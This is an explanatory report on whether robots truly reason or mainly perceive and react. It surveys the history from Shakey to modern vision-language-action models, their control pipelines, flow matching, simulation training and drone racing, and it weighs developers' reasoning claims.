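# Do Robots Reason, or Mainly Perceive and React? The Evidence and What It Means for Safety

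## What would count as reasoning in a robot, and who disputes it?

A robot reasons when it works out what to do from what it knows about its surroundings and its goal, rather than only repeating a movement that suited a similar scene before. Roboticists have argued since the 1960s about how much reasoning a useful robot needs. The argument returned in the 2020s, when robots began to fold laundry, inspect factories and run races. Some of their makers credit these skills to models that plan in words before they act. Other researchers credit them to better cameras, motors and control software, and see little general reasoning involved.

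In this report, a policy is the program or neural network that maps what a robot senses, together with any instruction, to what it does next. A low-level controller is a loop that turns the policy's motion commands into motor currents or torques and corrects errors many times a second. A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network trained on images and text that can describe a scene or answer questions about it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy, usually built around a VLM, that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the milk away" and outputs robot movements. Some VLAs also write text before or along with the movement, such as "the fridge is shut, so I will open it first". That text is the robot's stated reasoning, which the technical literature calls embodied chain of thought.

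### Three versions of one claim

Sceptics claim that robots have improved because they see and move better, not because they think better. They can mean quite different things by this.

The strongest skeptical claim is that robots do not reason at all, which a single good counterexample would disprove. Some famous performances do fit the claim. *Inside the Robot Mind*, a blog essay on the kung-fu routines of the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, traces the moves to motion-capture recordings of human experts. A simulated copy of the robot learned to imitate the recordings, and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) then refined the imitation until the real robot could do the moves without falling over. The robot did not perceive an opponent or plan an attack. However, a stage routine is weak evidence about robots that run on other software.

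A more careful sceptic accepts that some robots reason a little but denies that this explains the recent progress. Testing this causal claim requires removing a robot's reasoning while leaving its perception and motor control unchanged, then measuring how much its performance drops. The claim could still be true of a robot that passed every test of reasoning.

In the remaining version, which concerns only stated reasoning, robots produce reasoning text but the text does not drive their actions. The network might compute a movement in some other way and generate a plausible explanation alongside it. Such text may even improve performance without reflecting how the robot chose its action. This is called functional reasoning, as opposed to faithful reasoning, which does reflect how the robot chose.

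If robots did no reasoning at all, the two milder versions would more or less follow, but both could be true even if robots do reason. So a video of a robot solving a new problem counts against the blunt version, but it doesn't show what caused the progress or whether the robot's own explanations are true.

### Four tests that someone could run

In this report, higher-order reasoning means reaching an action through intermediate conclusions about the situation and the goal, so that the action changes correctly when a premise changes, even in cases not seen in training. The definition does not require the machine to be conscious or to think as people do. An observer can check much of it without examining the machine's internals.

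Suppose an owner asks a one-armed kitchen robot to put the milk away. The robot was trained on many demonstrations of one sequence: open the fridge, fetch the carton from the table, set it on the shelf, and shut the door.

The basic test is a counterfactual change, meaning a change to the scene or instruction that makes a different action correct. Suppose the owner adds that the fridge has broken down and that there is a cool box beside it. The milk should now go into the cool box. A robot that has only learned to associate cartons with fridges will still carry the milk to the warm fridge. It has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicted the right action in training but no longer does. A new tablecloth, by contrast, is a nuisance change, which leaves the original action correct, so the robot should carry on.

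A counterfactual test changes the situation so that a different action becomes correct, and the robot passes the pair of trials only if it chooses correctly both before and after the change. Suppose the correct action is to go to the fridge in one trial and to the cool box in the other. A robot that always goes to the fridge gets half of the single trials right but passes none of the pairs. A robot that chooses by coin toss gets, on average, half of the trials right and passes a quarter of the pairs. A 50% success rate on single trials could therefore come from a robot that ignores the changed premise completely.

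Another test is whether the robot can combine known steps in a new order. Suppose the owner hands the robot the carton while the fridge is still shut. The robot has only one arm, so it has to put the carton down, open the door, pick the carton up and store it. It can already do each movement, but no demonstration contained them in that order.

The robot may also need a fact that it cannot currently see. For example, it may have watched someone carry the cool box into the pantry and close the door ten minutes ago. The current camera image does not show where the box is, so the robot must either use what it saw earlier or go looking.

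Finally, the plan can fail partway, for example if the carton slips, splits and starts to leak. A good low-level controller with a persistent policy can retry, grasping the carton again and carrying on to the fridge. Revising the plan would mean pouring what is left into a jug, storing the jug and wiping the floor.

A robot may choose correctly and then drop the jug, so a fair test records the choice separately from the execution. A robot may also succeed because its training included broken fridges and leaking cartons. "Not met in training" is the part of the definition that outsiders will find hardest to verify, but without that condition, passing the test is only weak evidence of reasoning.

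### Between signal processing and reasoning

Signal processing and reasoning are two ends of a range, and not every robot system falls neatly under one heading. Most people would call keeping a two-legged machine upright signal processing. Much of what interests roboticists is closer to reasoning than that.

A planner that works by search has a list of facts and a list of actions, each with the conditions it needs and the facts it changes. It tries combinations of actions until one ends with the milk in the fridge. Such a program would find the put-down, open, pick-up, store sequence without a demonstration. Some people would still refuse to call this reasoning, because the program applies rules that a human wrote and cannot account for anything the human left out. For example, it cannot plan to bring a cloth for leaking milk if no rule mentions leaks.

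A VLM has roughly the opposite profile, because it completes patterns learned from data. It may well propose a cloth for spilled milk without anyone having written that rule, since people often write about the two together. It is hard to tell whether this is reasoning or recall until the familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer, as it does with the broken fridge.

Other systems mix the two. Michigan Robotics' *Robot Learning & Foundational Models*, a university overview of the field, describes learned world models, which help a robot predict the consequences of an action before it acts. A robot that compares several such predictions and picks the best is searching, but it uses learned expectations instead of written rules. The four tests apply to all of these designs because they concern what the robot does. They cannot show whether its stated reasoning is faithful, because a robot might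 pass all four while its text described a different process from the one that produced the action.

### Shakey, Moravec and Brooks

The search planner is an old idea. Between 1966 and 1972, researchers at SRI in California worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors. Computers elsewhere in the building controlled it by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), which collects the project's reports, describes a system with five levels. The vehicle was at the bottom. Above it were simple commands such as ROLL and TILT, then packaged skills such as PUSH and GO TO, which the engineers compared to an animal's instincts. The fourth level was a planner called STRIPS, and the fifth was an executive program called PLANEX, which carried out and monitored the plan.

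Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described STRIPS as searching a space of "world models" for one in which the goal is true. A world model was a set of logical statements about rooms, doors, boxes and the robot, unlike the learned predictors that go by the same name today. Each action turned one set of statements into another, and the chain of actions that led to the goal was the plan. Most of the tasks involved moving blocks between rooms. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) pointed out that people think such tasks need little skill, although they can require quite complex planning and execution.

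Measured against the four tests, Shakey could put known steps together in new orders, which is what STRIPS was for. Its stored map let it plan around things its camera did not currently show. Changing a premise changed the plan, provided the change reached the stored model. The ability to recover from failure came later. According to *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, a set of Williams College teaching notes, the 1969 version ran its plans without checking whether they were working, and almost every plan of any length failed at some point because of problems such as wheel slippage and measurement errors. The 1971 redesign moved the details of finding paths and moving objects into the packaged skills, which had their own error correction.

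So Shakey showed a narrow form of higher-order reasoning more than fifty years ago, but it could not cope with an ordinary room. The team gave it wedges and rectangular blocks, each painted a uniform red, grey or white, along with unmarked floor tiles and lighting so even that it almost eliminated shadows. They wrote of their work on machine vision that "the first step we have taken towards a general capability is very small indeed". Shakey is decent support for the view that perception was what robots lacked all along.

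Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to get computers to pass adult tests of abstract intellect, and very hard to give them a small child's skills of perception and movement. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he estimated that average computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow areas of rational thought such as chess and proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. These are rough, order-of-magnitude figures from an essay, not measurements. The contrast has lasted. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) compares AI systems that design new molecules with robots that struggle to use a pipette.

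Moravec listed common-sense knowledge and intuitive problem solving among the things that are difficult for machines, alongside vision and movement. Knowing what to do with a leaking milk carton belongs in that group, while chess belongs with the easier tasks. Sceptics of robot reasoning sometimes misread him as saying that thinking was easy and already solved, leaving only perception and physical skill to work on.

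Rodney Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew a more radical conclusion in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991). He rejected the design in which perception builds an internal model of the world, a central planner uses it to choose actions, and the motors carry them out. His robots instead ran independent activities in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensing and action. He reported that they operated without supervision in ordinary offices, whereas Shakey had needed a specially built room. A companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), argued that the standard design of computers had pushed AI towards a model of thought very different from biological intelligence.

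If Brooks was right, lacking a reasoning module is not a defect, and asking where a capable robot keeps its reasoning may be the wrong question. His case is strongest for moving around a building and looks weaker for tasks like finding the cool box in the pantry. A robot that stores no facts could open doors until it found the box, but a robot that remembered the location would go straight there, and some errands leave no time for a search.

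The two camps never fully agreed. In Seabra Lopes and Connell's survey of researchers' views, three decades after Shakey, Nilsson still expected sufficiently advanced robots to need logic-based representation and reasoning, while Brooks named visual object recognition as the real challenge.

### Who holds what today

Developers now use "reasoning" as a product category. NVIDIA's *What Is Reasoning VLA?* defines a reasoning vision-language-action (VLA) model as one that combines perception, language and action with step-by-step reasoning. Its example is a robot told to "go to the cafeteria and grab an apple", which splits the task into navigation and grasping. NVIDIA also claims that the model's written reasoning traces let users understand why it made a decision. This would require the traces to reflect how the model actually reached the decision, and NVIDIA's page includes no measurement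 showing that they do.

Boston Dynamics has equipped its four-legged robot Spot with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google DeepMind presents as an "embodied reasoning" model. Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics' Robot Dog Can Now Read Gauges, Spot Spills, and Reason*, relaying IEEE Spectrum's account of the announcement, lists industrial inspection jobs such as reading gauges and noticing spills. Both tasks could require little more than perception. Spot's new ability to recognise when to call on another AI tool is closer to what the four tests are meant to detect. Rogers (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain* that DeepMind wants to go further and is putting its Gemini models inside humanoids. The start-up Skild AI has a similar ambition, which Fortune (2026) describes as "generally intelligent software" that could serve as the brain of any robot.

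The doubters include people who build robots for a living. Gill Pratt, chief executive of the Toyota Research Institute, credits the advance of humanoids to better AI "brains" but still lists real reasoning among the unsolved problems, according to *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, the institute's short summary of an interview he gave in April 2026. He apparently thinks a robot's "brain" can improve without reasoning any better. Herman Bruyninckx, a roboticist at KU Leuven, told Innovation Origins that robots lack abstraction and any grasp of what their users intend, and that they need higher-order logic to know why they should do something. He said this about fifty years after Shakey, so his criticism probably predates VLAs. Brooks also remains a critic, and in a recent essay he called the idea that humanoids will step into human manual jobs within decades "pure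 fantasy thinking".

John Black of Brain Corp, which makes robots for cleaning floors and checking shop shelves, raises a different worry in NDTV's *Robots Pour Cocktails And Run Marathons, But Still Can't Multitask*. He says VLAs and world models are a "black box" and nowhere near the safety levels required. His objection would stand even if the models reasoned well, because it concerns what anyone can know about how they reach an action.

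Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the California robotics lab Pantograph, holds nearly the opposite view to the sceptics. He argues in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dextrous acts, the AI needed to chain them into complex tasks will already be available. The same article reports that Astra, an OpenAI language model with no special design for the physical world, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm. This counts against the claim that robots do no reasoning, but it is one demonstration in a news story, and a painting doesn't settle any of the four tests. Gajewski's position is still consistent with the moderate sceptic's account of the past, because if dexterity is the bottleneck, recent gains may have come mostly from improving it.

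Some accounts do not fit this division. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that no single innovation explains the recent jump in humanoid performance. He listed much better hardware, new algorithms, and learned walking controllers that engineers train in simulation and transfer to real machines. Karol Hausman, co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, warns in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) that people judge robots badly because acrobatics impress them, while picking up a Coke can is very hard. The article identifies generalisation as the missing capacity, which includes handling unfamiliar objects as much as unfamiliar problems. Training methods do not fit the division either. Reinforcement learning helped refine Unitree's kung-fu routine, and NVIDIA lists it among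 the techniques that teach its models to write out their reasoning.

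## How does a robot get from camera images to movement?

To follow the instruction "put the plate on the stove", a robot has to turn camera images and those six words into currents in a dozen or more motors. It does this in steps that run at different rates, from once every few seconds to a thousand times a second. Only some of these steps could involve reasoning. No single developer publishes every step, but several published systems together cover them all.

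### One instruction, from camera to motor

The robot starts with a snapshot of the scene and of itself. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a setup with one overhead camera and one on each wrist. A program on the robot keeps the latest images and joint readings (how far each joint has turned) and sends them off with the written instruction. Figure's humanoid also has cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips, according to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*. Cameras commonly deliver about 30 images a second, and joint sensors report much more often. This step is measurement, so none of the four tests applies to it.

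A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 920,000 numbers. The vision encoder, the first part of a typical VLA, cuts the image into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers that summarises its content. A language model then processes these lists together with the words of the instruction. At this stage, the model has to link a word in the instruction to the right object where it currently appears in the image, which is called grounding. Good grounding lets the robot cope with nuisance changes, such as a plate in a new spot. Grounding is still perception, because a robot can locate both the plate and the stove without working out that a pan on the stove leaves no room for the plate.

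*RoboECC* (2026) reports that unoptimised vision-language-action models (VLAs) run at 3 to 5 hertz (Hz, times per second), too slow for real-time control, which needs new actions at more than 30 Hz.

Some robots then write a plan. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on an earlier version of its robot models, describes a VLA that splits an instruction into segments of a few seconds, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe", and can split these further into motions such as "close the gripper". For the plate, the robot needs a new line of text only every few seconds. The four tests bear most directly on this step, because any sentence like "the pan is in the way, so I will move it first" would appear here. Many VLAs go straight from encoded images to movement without writing a plan. They might still reach the same conclusion inside the network, so the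 missing text doesn't prove that they don't reason.

Next the VLA outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) measures a version of π0, a widely used VLA from Physical Intelligence, with 50 actions per chunk and 14 numbers per action, or 700 numbers in total. At 50 actions per second (50 Hz), the robot carries out a chunk in one second. An observer can often see the robot's choice when the arm starts towards either the plate or the pan.

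Chunks let a slow network drive a fast arm, but the arm may be acting on an old picture. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports a simple case, in which an industrial arm picked up a cup and dropped it into a basket. The arm carried out 25 actions at 20 Hz, which took 1.25 seconds, and then stood still until the next chunk arrived. If $S$ is the number of actions in a chunk, $\Delta t$ the time between actions and $L$ the delay for each request, the average rate is roughly

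$$f = \frac{S}{L + S\,\Delta t}$$

The formula gives 25 / (0.111 + 1.25), or about 18.4 actions a second, for the shortest delay in the test, 0.111 seconds. For the longest delay, 3.65 seconds, it gives 5.1 actions a second, and the arm spends about three-quarters of its time waiting. The measured rates were slightly lower, at 17.7 and 5.0, because the formula leaves out other overhead.

*Toward Real-Time VLAs* avoids the wait between chunks by requesting the next chunk of commands while the arm is still carrying out the current one. A separate program sends the individual commands at a steady rate and blends the old chunk into the new. The arm no longer stops between chunks, but its movements are still based on images captured earlier.

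Finally, the low-level controller turns each commanded position into a torque, or turning force. A common rule is

$$T = K_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's angle, $\dot q$ is its speed, and engineers choose the constants $K_p$ and $K_d$. Suppose the elbow's target is 40 degrees, and it is at 38 degrees and moving towards the target at 4 degrees a second. With $K_p = 5$ and $K_d = 0.5$, the torque is 5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 newton metres. The motor electronics supply the current that produces this torque, the joint moves, and the loop repeats, often around 1,000 times a second. If the plate is heavier than expected, the elbow sags, the error grows and the controller increases the torque. The controller has no information about plates or stoves, so it would keep holding the plate over the stove even if the stove were on fire.

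### Learning from demonstrations

VLAs learn to move mainly from recordings of people operating robots. A person steers the arms remotely while a computer records the images, the joint readings, the instruction and the operator's next movements. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each recorded moment resembles what the operator did next. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that DeepMind collected thousands of hours of such recordings over 12 months on a fleet of two-armed robots for the first version of its robot model. The training data also included web documents, computer code and questions about images, from which a VLA can learn about objects that no operator handled.

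Adapting a trained model takes far less data. The cup-moving arm needed 80 demonstrations. Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that DeepMind's smaller VLA can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The amount of data still matters a lot. That VLA's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), reports that the success rate on one unfamiliar robot rises from 6.7% to 53.3% as the hours of data per task increase.

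Developers also try to use recordings from one robot to train another. DeepMind's version 1.5 used a method called Motion Transfer, which trains a single network on data from several robot bodies. In DeepMind's tests, one two-armed robot performed tasks that operators had recorded only on another. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), the developers added a shared sense of touch to version 2.5, based on 5,000 hours of object handling.

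A recording shows what the operator did but usually not why. Suppose operators always moved a pan off the stove before setting the plate down. The network might learn that plates need a clear surface, or it might only learn to make a certain arm movement when a pan is in view. Testing it with a folded towel on the stove instead of a pan would help show which it had learned.

### How flow matching turns noise into a movement

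Copying the operators' average movement would make the robot fail in some scenes. Suppose a tall pot stands between the robot's hand and the free part of the stove, and half the operators went round it on the left and half on the right. The average of their movements would go straight into the pot. π0 and many other recent VLAs instead use flow matching, which trains the model to turn random numbers into one of the demonstrated movements.

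In training, the computer takes a demonstrated action $a$ and some random noise $\varepsilon$. It picks a time $t$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

$$x_t = (1 - t)\,\varepsilon + t\,a$$

At $t = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t = 1$ it is the demonstrated action. Getting from one to the other in a straight line at constant speed requires the velocity $a - \varepsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ sees the mixture, the time and an observation $o$, which stands for the encoded images, the instruction and the joint readings. Training makes the network's velocity match the correct one as closely as possible, by minimising the average of

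$$\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (a - \varepsilon) \rVert^2$$

For example, suppose the operator went right ($a = 1$), the noise was 0.2 and $t$ was 0.25. The mixture is then 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4, and the network should output 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

When the robot is working, it has no demonstration to aim for. It draws fresh noise and follows the network's velocity in $N$ small steps, each time replacing $x$ with $x + v_\theta / N$. Suppose the noise comes from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A perfectly trained network then gives the average of all the velocities that passed through the same point at the same time in training. Starting from 0.6 and taking four steps, the robot gets these values:

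| Time $t$ | Current value | Velocity | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | −0.600 | 0.450 |
| 0.25 | 0.450 | −0.337 | 0.366 |
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.516 | 0.495 |
| 0.75 | 0.495 | 2.020 | 1.000 |

The value first drifts towards the middle, because early on it contains little information about either side. Then it moves to +1, and the hand passes the pot on the right. If the value had started at −0.6, it would have ended at −1, and the hand would have passed on the left. A real VLA does this for all 700 numbers of a chunk at once, which keeps successive movements consistent. The standard π0 setup takes ten steps, and *Toward Real-Time VLAs* cuts this to two to save time.

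In this example, a random number decides between left and right. A robot that explained its choice with "I went right because there was more room" would be making the reason up, even though the movement was fine. The formulas also include no check for whether the stove is hot or the plate is plastic. The robot can take such facts into account only through $o$, as part of what the network has extracted from the images, the instruction and any plan it has written.

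### Practice in simulation

Demonstrations are harder to get for walking, since an operator can't easily balance a two-legged machine by remote control. Engineers mostly use reinforcement learning in a physics simulator instead. The simulated robot tries out movements, and the software scores each moment, for example with points for keeping to the commanded speed and deductions for wasted energy or a fall. Training aims to maximise the expected total

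$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k r_k\right]$$

where $r_k$ is the score at step $k$, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later points count a little less. After each round, training makes the actions that led to better totals than usual more likely and the others less likely. Engineers vary the friction, weight and motor strength between simulated copies, so that the policy does not depend on one exact set of conditions. They then transfer it to the real robot.

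Figure, a California maker of humanoids, built the balance layer of its Helix 02 software this way. It used more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and over 200,000 simulated environments, according to company figures relayed by the French site Aruco. The layer replaced about 109,500 lines of hand-written code. Third-party notes in Alex Knowledge Base describe it as a small network that receives the state of the joints and the motion of the robot's base. If the notes are right, the layer receives no images or instructions.

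A walking policy trained on thousands of slippery floors can adjust its step on ice in direct response to sensor signals that its foot is slipping, without first concluding that the floor is icy. Because the new step is correct, the policy can appear to pass a counterfactual test, even though the situation is not new to it.

World models also learn from recordings, but they predict what an action will lead to instead of choosing one. Given the current scene and the action "set the plate on the rim of the pan", a world model might predict that the plate will end up on the floor, and the robot could reject that action before carrying it out.

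Developers also sometimes limit prediction to training. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general-purpose model, generated thousands of simulated trials for Gemini Robotics 2.5 from scenes recorded by real cameras. A robot that has practised in such simulations may then act without predicting anything. Simulation also saves testing time. While developing Gemini Robotics 1.5, DeepMind ran more than 90% of its evaluation trials in simulation.

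### Three ways to arrange the parts

The oldest of the three designs is the modular pipeline, which gives each job to a separate program. One program detects the plate and the stove in the image. Another estimates their positions in three dimensions and tracks them as the robot moves. A motion planner searches for a collision-free path for the arm, and a feedback controller moves the arm along it. Shinde (2026), in *Vision-language-action models are the next leap in autonomous robotics*, argues that the hand-tuned connections between the programs work for simple, well-defined tasks but work less well when surroundings change. This criticism seems fair for homes, but when a modular robot drops a plate, engineers can check which program caused the error.

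The motion planner also does a little reasoning. If someone moves the pan, the planner finds a new path around it without having encountered that arrangement before. Like other search planners, though, it won't take the pan off the stove unless an engineer has given it that action.

A VLA replaces most of the pipeline with one network. Engineers don't have to build connections between detection and planning by hand, but they also have fewer intermediate results to inspect. Running a VLA in the cloud leaves little time for the internet connection. The survey *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes two-armed assembly with models such as π0 on a remote server, in a cycle of 100 milliseconds (ms). The model's computation takes 70 to 80 ms, and passing images through ROS, a common set of robot software, takes another 6 to 18 ms,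 which leaves 2 to 24 ms for the connection. Using the camera makers' own software cuts the image transfer to 1.5 to 3 ms and leaves 17 to 28.5 ms.

Some robots use a slow model to plan and a fast model to control movement, a design SiliconANGLE describes as common in humanoids. In *Helix*, Figure's 2025 software, a vision-language model (VLM) interprets the scene at 7 to 9 Hz and a smaller network outputs movements at 200 Hz. The smaller network therefore produces more than 20 outputs for each new reading of the scene. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes an added balance layer that runs at 1,000 Hz.

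Figure trained the slow and fast parts of the original Helix together, and they communicate in lists of numbers that people can't read. DeepMind's planner sends instructions to its action model in ordinary language. This makes the split between DeepMind's two models easier to study, because an experimenter can read an instruction, change it, and see whether the arm does something else.

The designs overlap in practice. Figure calls Helix a VLA even though it has two parts. Some of the older pipeline also remains in use beneath the new networks. For example, Google DeepMind recommends using its on-device VLA with low-level controllers that handle balance, force and collision avoidance.

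| System | Slow part | Fast part | Where the slow part runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix and Helix 02 (2025–2026) | 7–9 Hz in the first version | 200 Hz; balance layer at 1,000 Hz in Helix 02 | On the robot in the first version | Figure |
| Gemini Robotics (2025) | Under 160 ms per request | 50 Hz | Cloud | *Gemini Robotics* |
| SmolVLA on an industrial arm (2026) | One request per 25 actions | 20 Hz while moving, 5.0–17.7 Hz on average | Varied between tests | *vla.cpp* |
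| Two-armed assembly with models such as π0 (2026) | 70–80 ms per request | 10 Hz | Cloud | *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* |

The high rates in the table describe how smoothly and quickly a robot can correct its movements. A robot with a 1,000 Hz balance layer may reason no better than one that moves at 10 Hz.

### How Google DeepMind divides the work

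On 30 July 2026, DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of three models. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER for "embodied reasoning") is a VLM that plans tasks and tracks their progress. The second model, also called Gemini Robotics 2, is a VLA that controls the body. On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself. Parada gives the example of a humanoid told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". It walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin.

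ER 2 takes in text, images, video and sound but outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), so it cannot move a joint by itself. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers register a VLA or a navigation program as a tool that ER 2 can call. To move the plate, ER 2 might call the VLA with "pick up the plate", watch the video until the gripper holds the plate, and then call the VLA again with "put it on the stove". It can work out the next step while the arm is still carrying out the current one.

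DeepMind also tested ER 2 with a person steering the robot remotely in place of the VLA. This test is useful for the dispute about reasoning because a skilled operator removes many of the motor errors, so a failure is more likely to come from the plan.

Tracking progress is hard. Hansen and Xu report a test in which ER 2 had to say how far along a task was, in five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In another test, it had to identify the exact moment of an event, and it reached 91.3% accuracy with an average error of 0.96 seconds. One of their examples is when to stop pouring coffee. An error of a second could overfill the cup, so a fast policy with its own view of the cup would be a better choice for stopping the pour.

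DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a new VLA, on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). The division of labour stayed the same. In a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, the reasoning model followed the workflow while the action model controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid sorting metal parts into trays. DeepMind reported a 96% success rate.

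Google DeepMind claims that both parts reason. Its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, says that the VLA "uses reasoning to adapt its behavior", and Parada wrote in July that version 2 lets robots "reason through every movement". Parada's claim is hard to believe if taken literally. If the VLA still produces anything like the 50 actions a second of the 2025 version, it can't be writing a sentence about each one. It could reason about segments of a few seconds, as version 1.5 did, but that would be a much more modest claim.

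Much of this system runs remotely. Developers reach ER 2 over the internet, and UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, citing Ars Technica, says that version 2.5 also runs on cloud servers, which causes some delay. On-Device 2 is for places where a connection is missing or too slow. In the 2025 version, DeepMind split the VLA between a large network in the cloud that processed the images and a small decoder on the robot that turned the result into movements and compensated for the delay. Parada does not say in the July post whether version 2 keeps this split.

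The 2025 system took about 250 ms to turn images into a new chunk, and an arm running at 50 Hz carries out 12 or 13 actions in that time. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that the cloud's output describes the scene as it was when the images were taken. If someone slides the plate along the counter at half a metre a second, it has moved 12.5 centimetres by the time the new chunk arrives. The robot could reach for the wrong place even though its plan was right, and a video of the failure wouldn't show whether the reasoning or the delay caused it.

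## How far have robots come through better perception and control?

Some of the most impressive robots of recent years walk over rubble, carry fridges and beat champion drone pilots using policies that never produce an explicit plan. Better sensors and motors and far more practice in simulation seem to explain most of what these robots can do. This explanation is harder to defend for robots in factories and on public roads, where moving well is only part of the job.

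### Walking, lifting and jumping

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, trained a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged Swiss robot, entirely in simulation. They began with a "teacher" policy that received information no real robot has, such as the exact shape of the ground and the friction under each foot. A "student" policy then learned to make the same movements from a recent history of joint readings and body motion, without camera images. The real ANYmal crossed mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water, none of which had been included in its training.

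The history matters because it contains clues about the ground. If a foot stops earlier than expected, it has probably hit a step, and the policy can lift the next foot higher. This is arguably a conclusion about something the robot can't see, but it only concerns where to put a foot, and the robot would make the same adjustment whatever its task.

Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added a map of the ground ahead built from depth-sensor data. Such maps are often wrong, since tall grass can look like solid ground, so the policy learned to rely less on the map when it conflicted with sensor readings from the legs. ANYmal then completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

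Boston Dynamics trained its humanoid Atlas in a similar way to squat, pick up a small fridge and carry it across a laboratory. According to Chip.pl's *Przełom w robotyce humanoidalnej* (2026), the training starts from a reference motion, either an animation or a recording of a person steering the robot. The simulated Atlas then earns rewards for keeping its grip and balance while the software varies the load's weight and position, the strength of the grip and the friction of the floor. The company says Atlas practised for millions of hours, with many simulated copies running in parallel.

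Atlas relies mainly on proprioception, the sensing of its own joints, forces and balance, and much less on its cameras. It trained with loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kg), yet it carried a fridge of more than 100 pounds (45 kg), over 40% heavier than anything in its training. This is real generalisation, but it doesn't require reasoning about the situation, because a controller that pushes harder when a joint sags can partly compensate for an unfamiliar weight. The hardware also helped. Chip.pl explains that the new Atlas has symmetrical limbs and only two types of actuator, which makes it easier to simulate accurately.

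In November 2026, Boston Dynamics showed an Atlas with wheels in place of feet. It balanced on one wheel and spun 360 degrees in the air. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning in simulation, the robot landed the jump on its first attempt. An engineer on the project said that training had enabled Atlas to roll on its wheels during a sideways dash. Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026), relaying The Robot Report, says the software combined reinforcement learning with classical motor control based on a model of the robot's body.

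All of this comes from the developer's own video of an experimental machine. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do. The company's first-attempt claim, if true, addresses part of that concern. The jump is also weak evidence for or against reasoning, because it didn't require the robot to choose a goal or revise a plan.

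### Drone racing against human champions

Drone racing allows a more direct comparison with people, because both sides fly the same kind of machine round the same course. In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced a drone called Swift against three human champions through a course of seven gates. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and recorded the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human time.

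Swift's perception software finds the corners of the gates in the camera images and combines them with motion measurements to estimate where the drone is. The policy receives the drone's estimated position, speed and orientation, the position of the next gate's corners relative to the drone, and its own previous command, but no images. It outputs a total thrust and three turning rates, which a low-level controller converts into motor speeds.

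The researchers trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which they corrected with a small amount of data from real flights. Leaving out a constant, the main reward at step $k$ was the progress made towards the next gate:

$$r_k = d_{k-1} - d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance to the gate. Other terms rewarded the drone for keeping the gate in view and penalised crashes and jerky commands. If the drone flies 10 metres towards a gate, the progress rewards before discounting add up to 10 however long it takes. The discount on later points, $\gamma$, favours speed. With $\gamma = 0.99$, covering the 10 metres in ten equal steps earns about 9.56 points, while twenty steps earn about 9.10. A faster drone also starts earning points for the following gate sooner.

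Swift learned to fly at the level of a champion from a simple score and enough practice, without using words at any stage. This is about the strongest evidence for the perception-and-control view, but it comes from a very controlled setting. The researchers trained Swift for one course and gave it a map of the gates. Its policy received no information about the opposing drone, so it could not decide to block or avoid it. Of the ten races Swift lost, four involved a collision with the opponent and four a collision with a gate. The human pilots could sometimes continue after a crash, which Swift had never learned to do.

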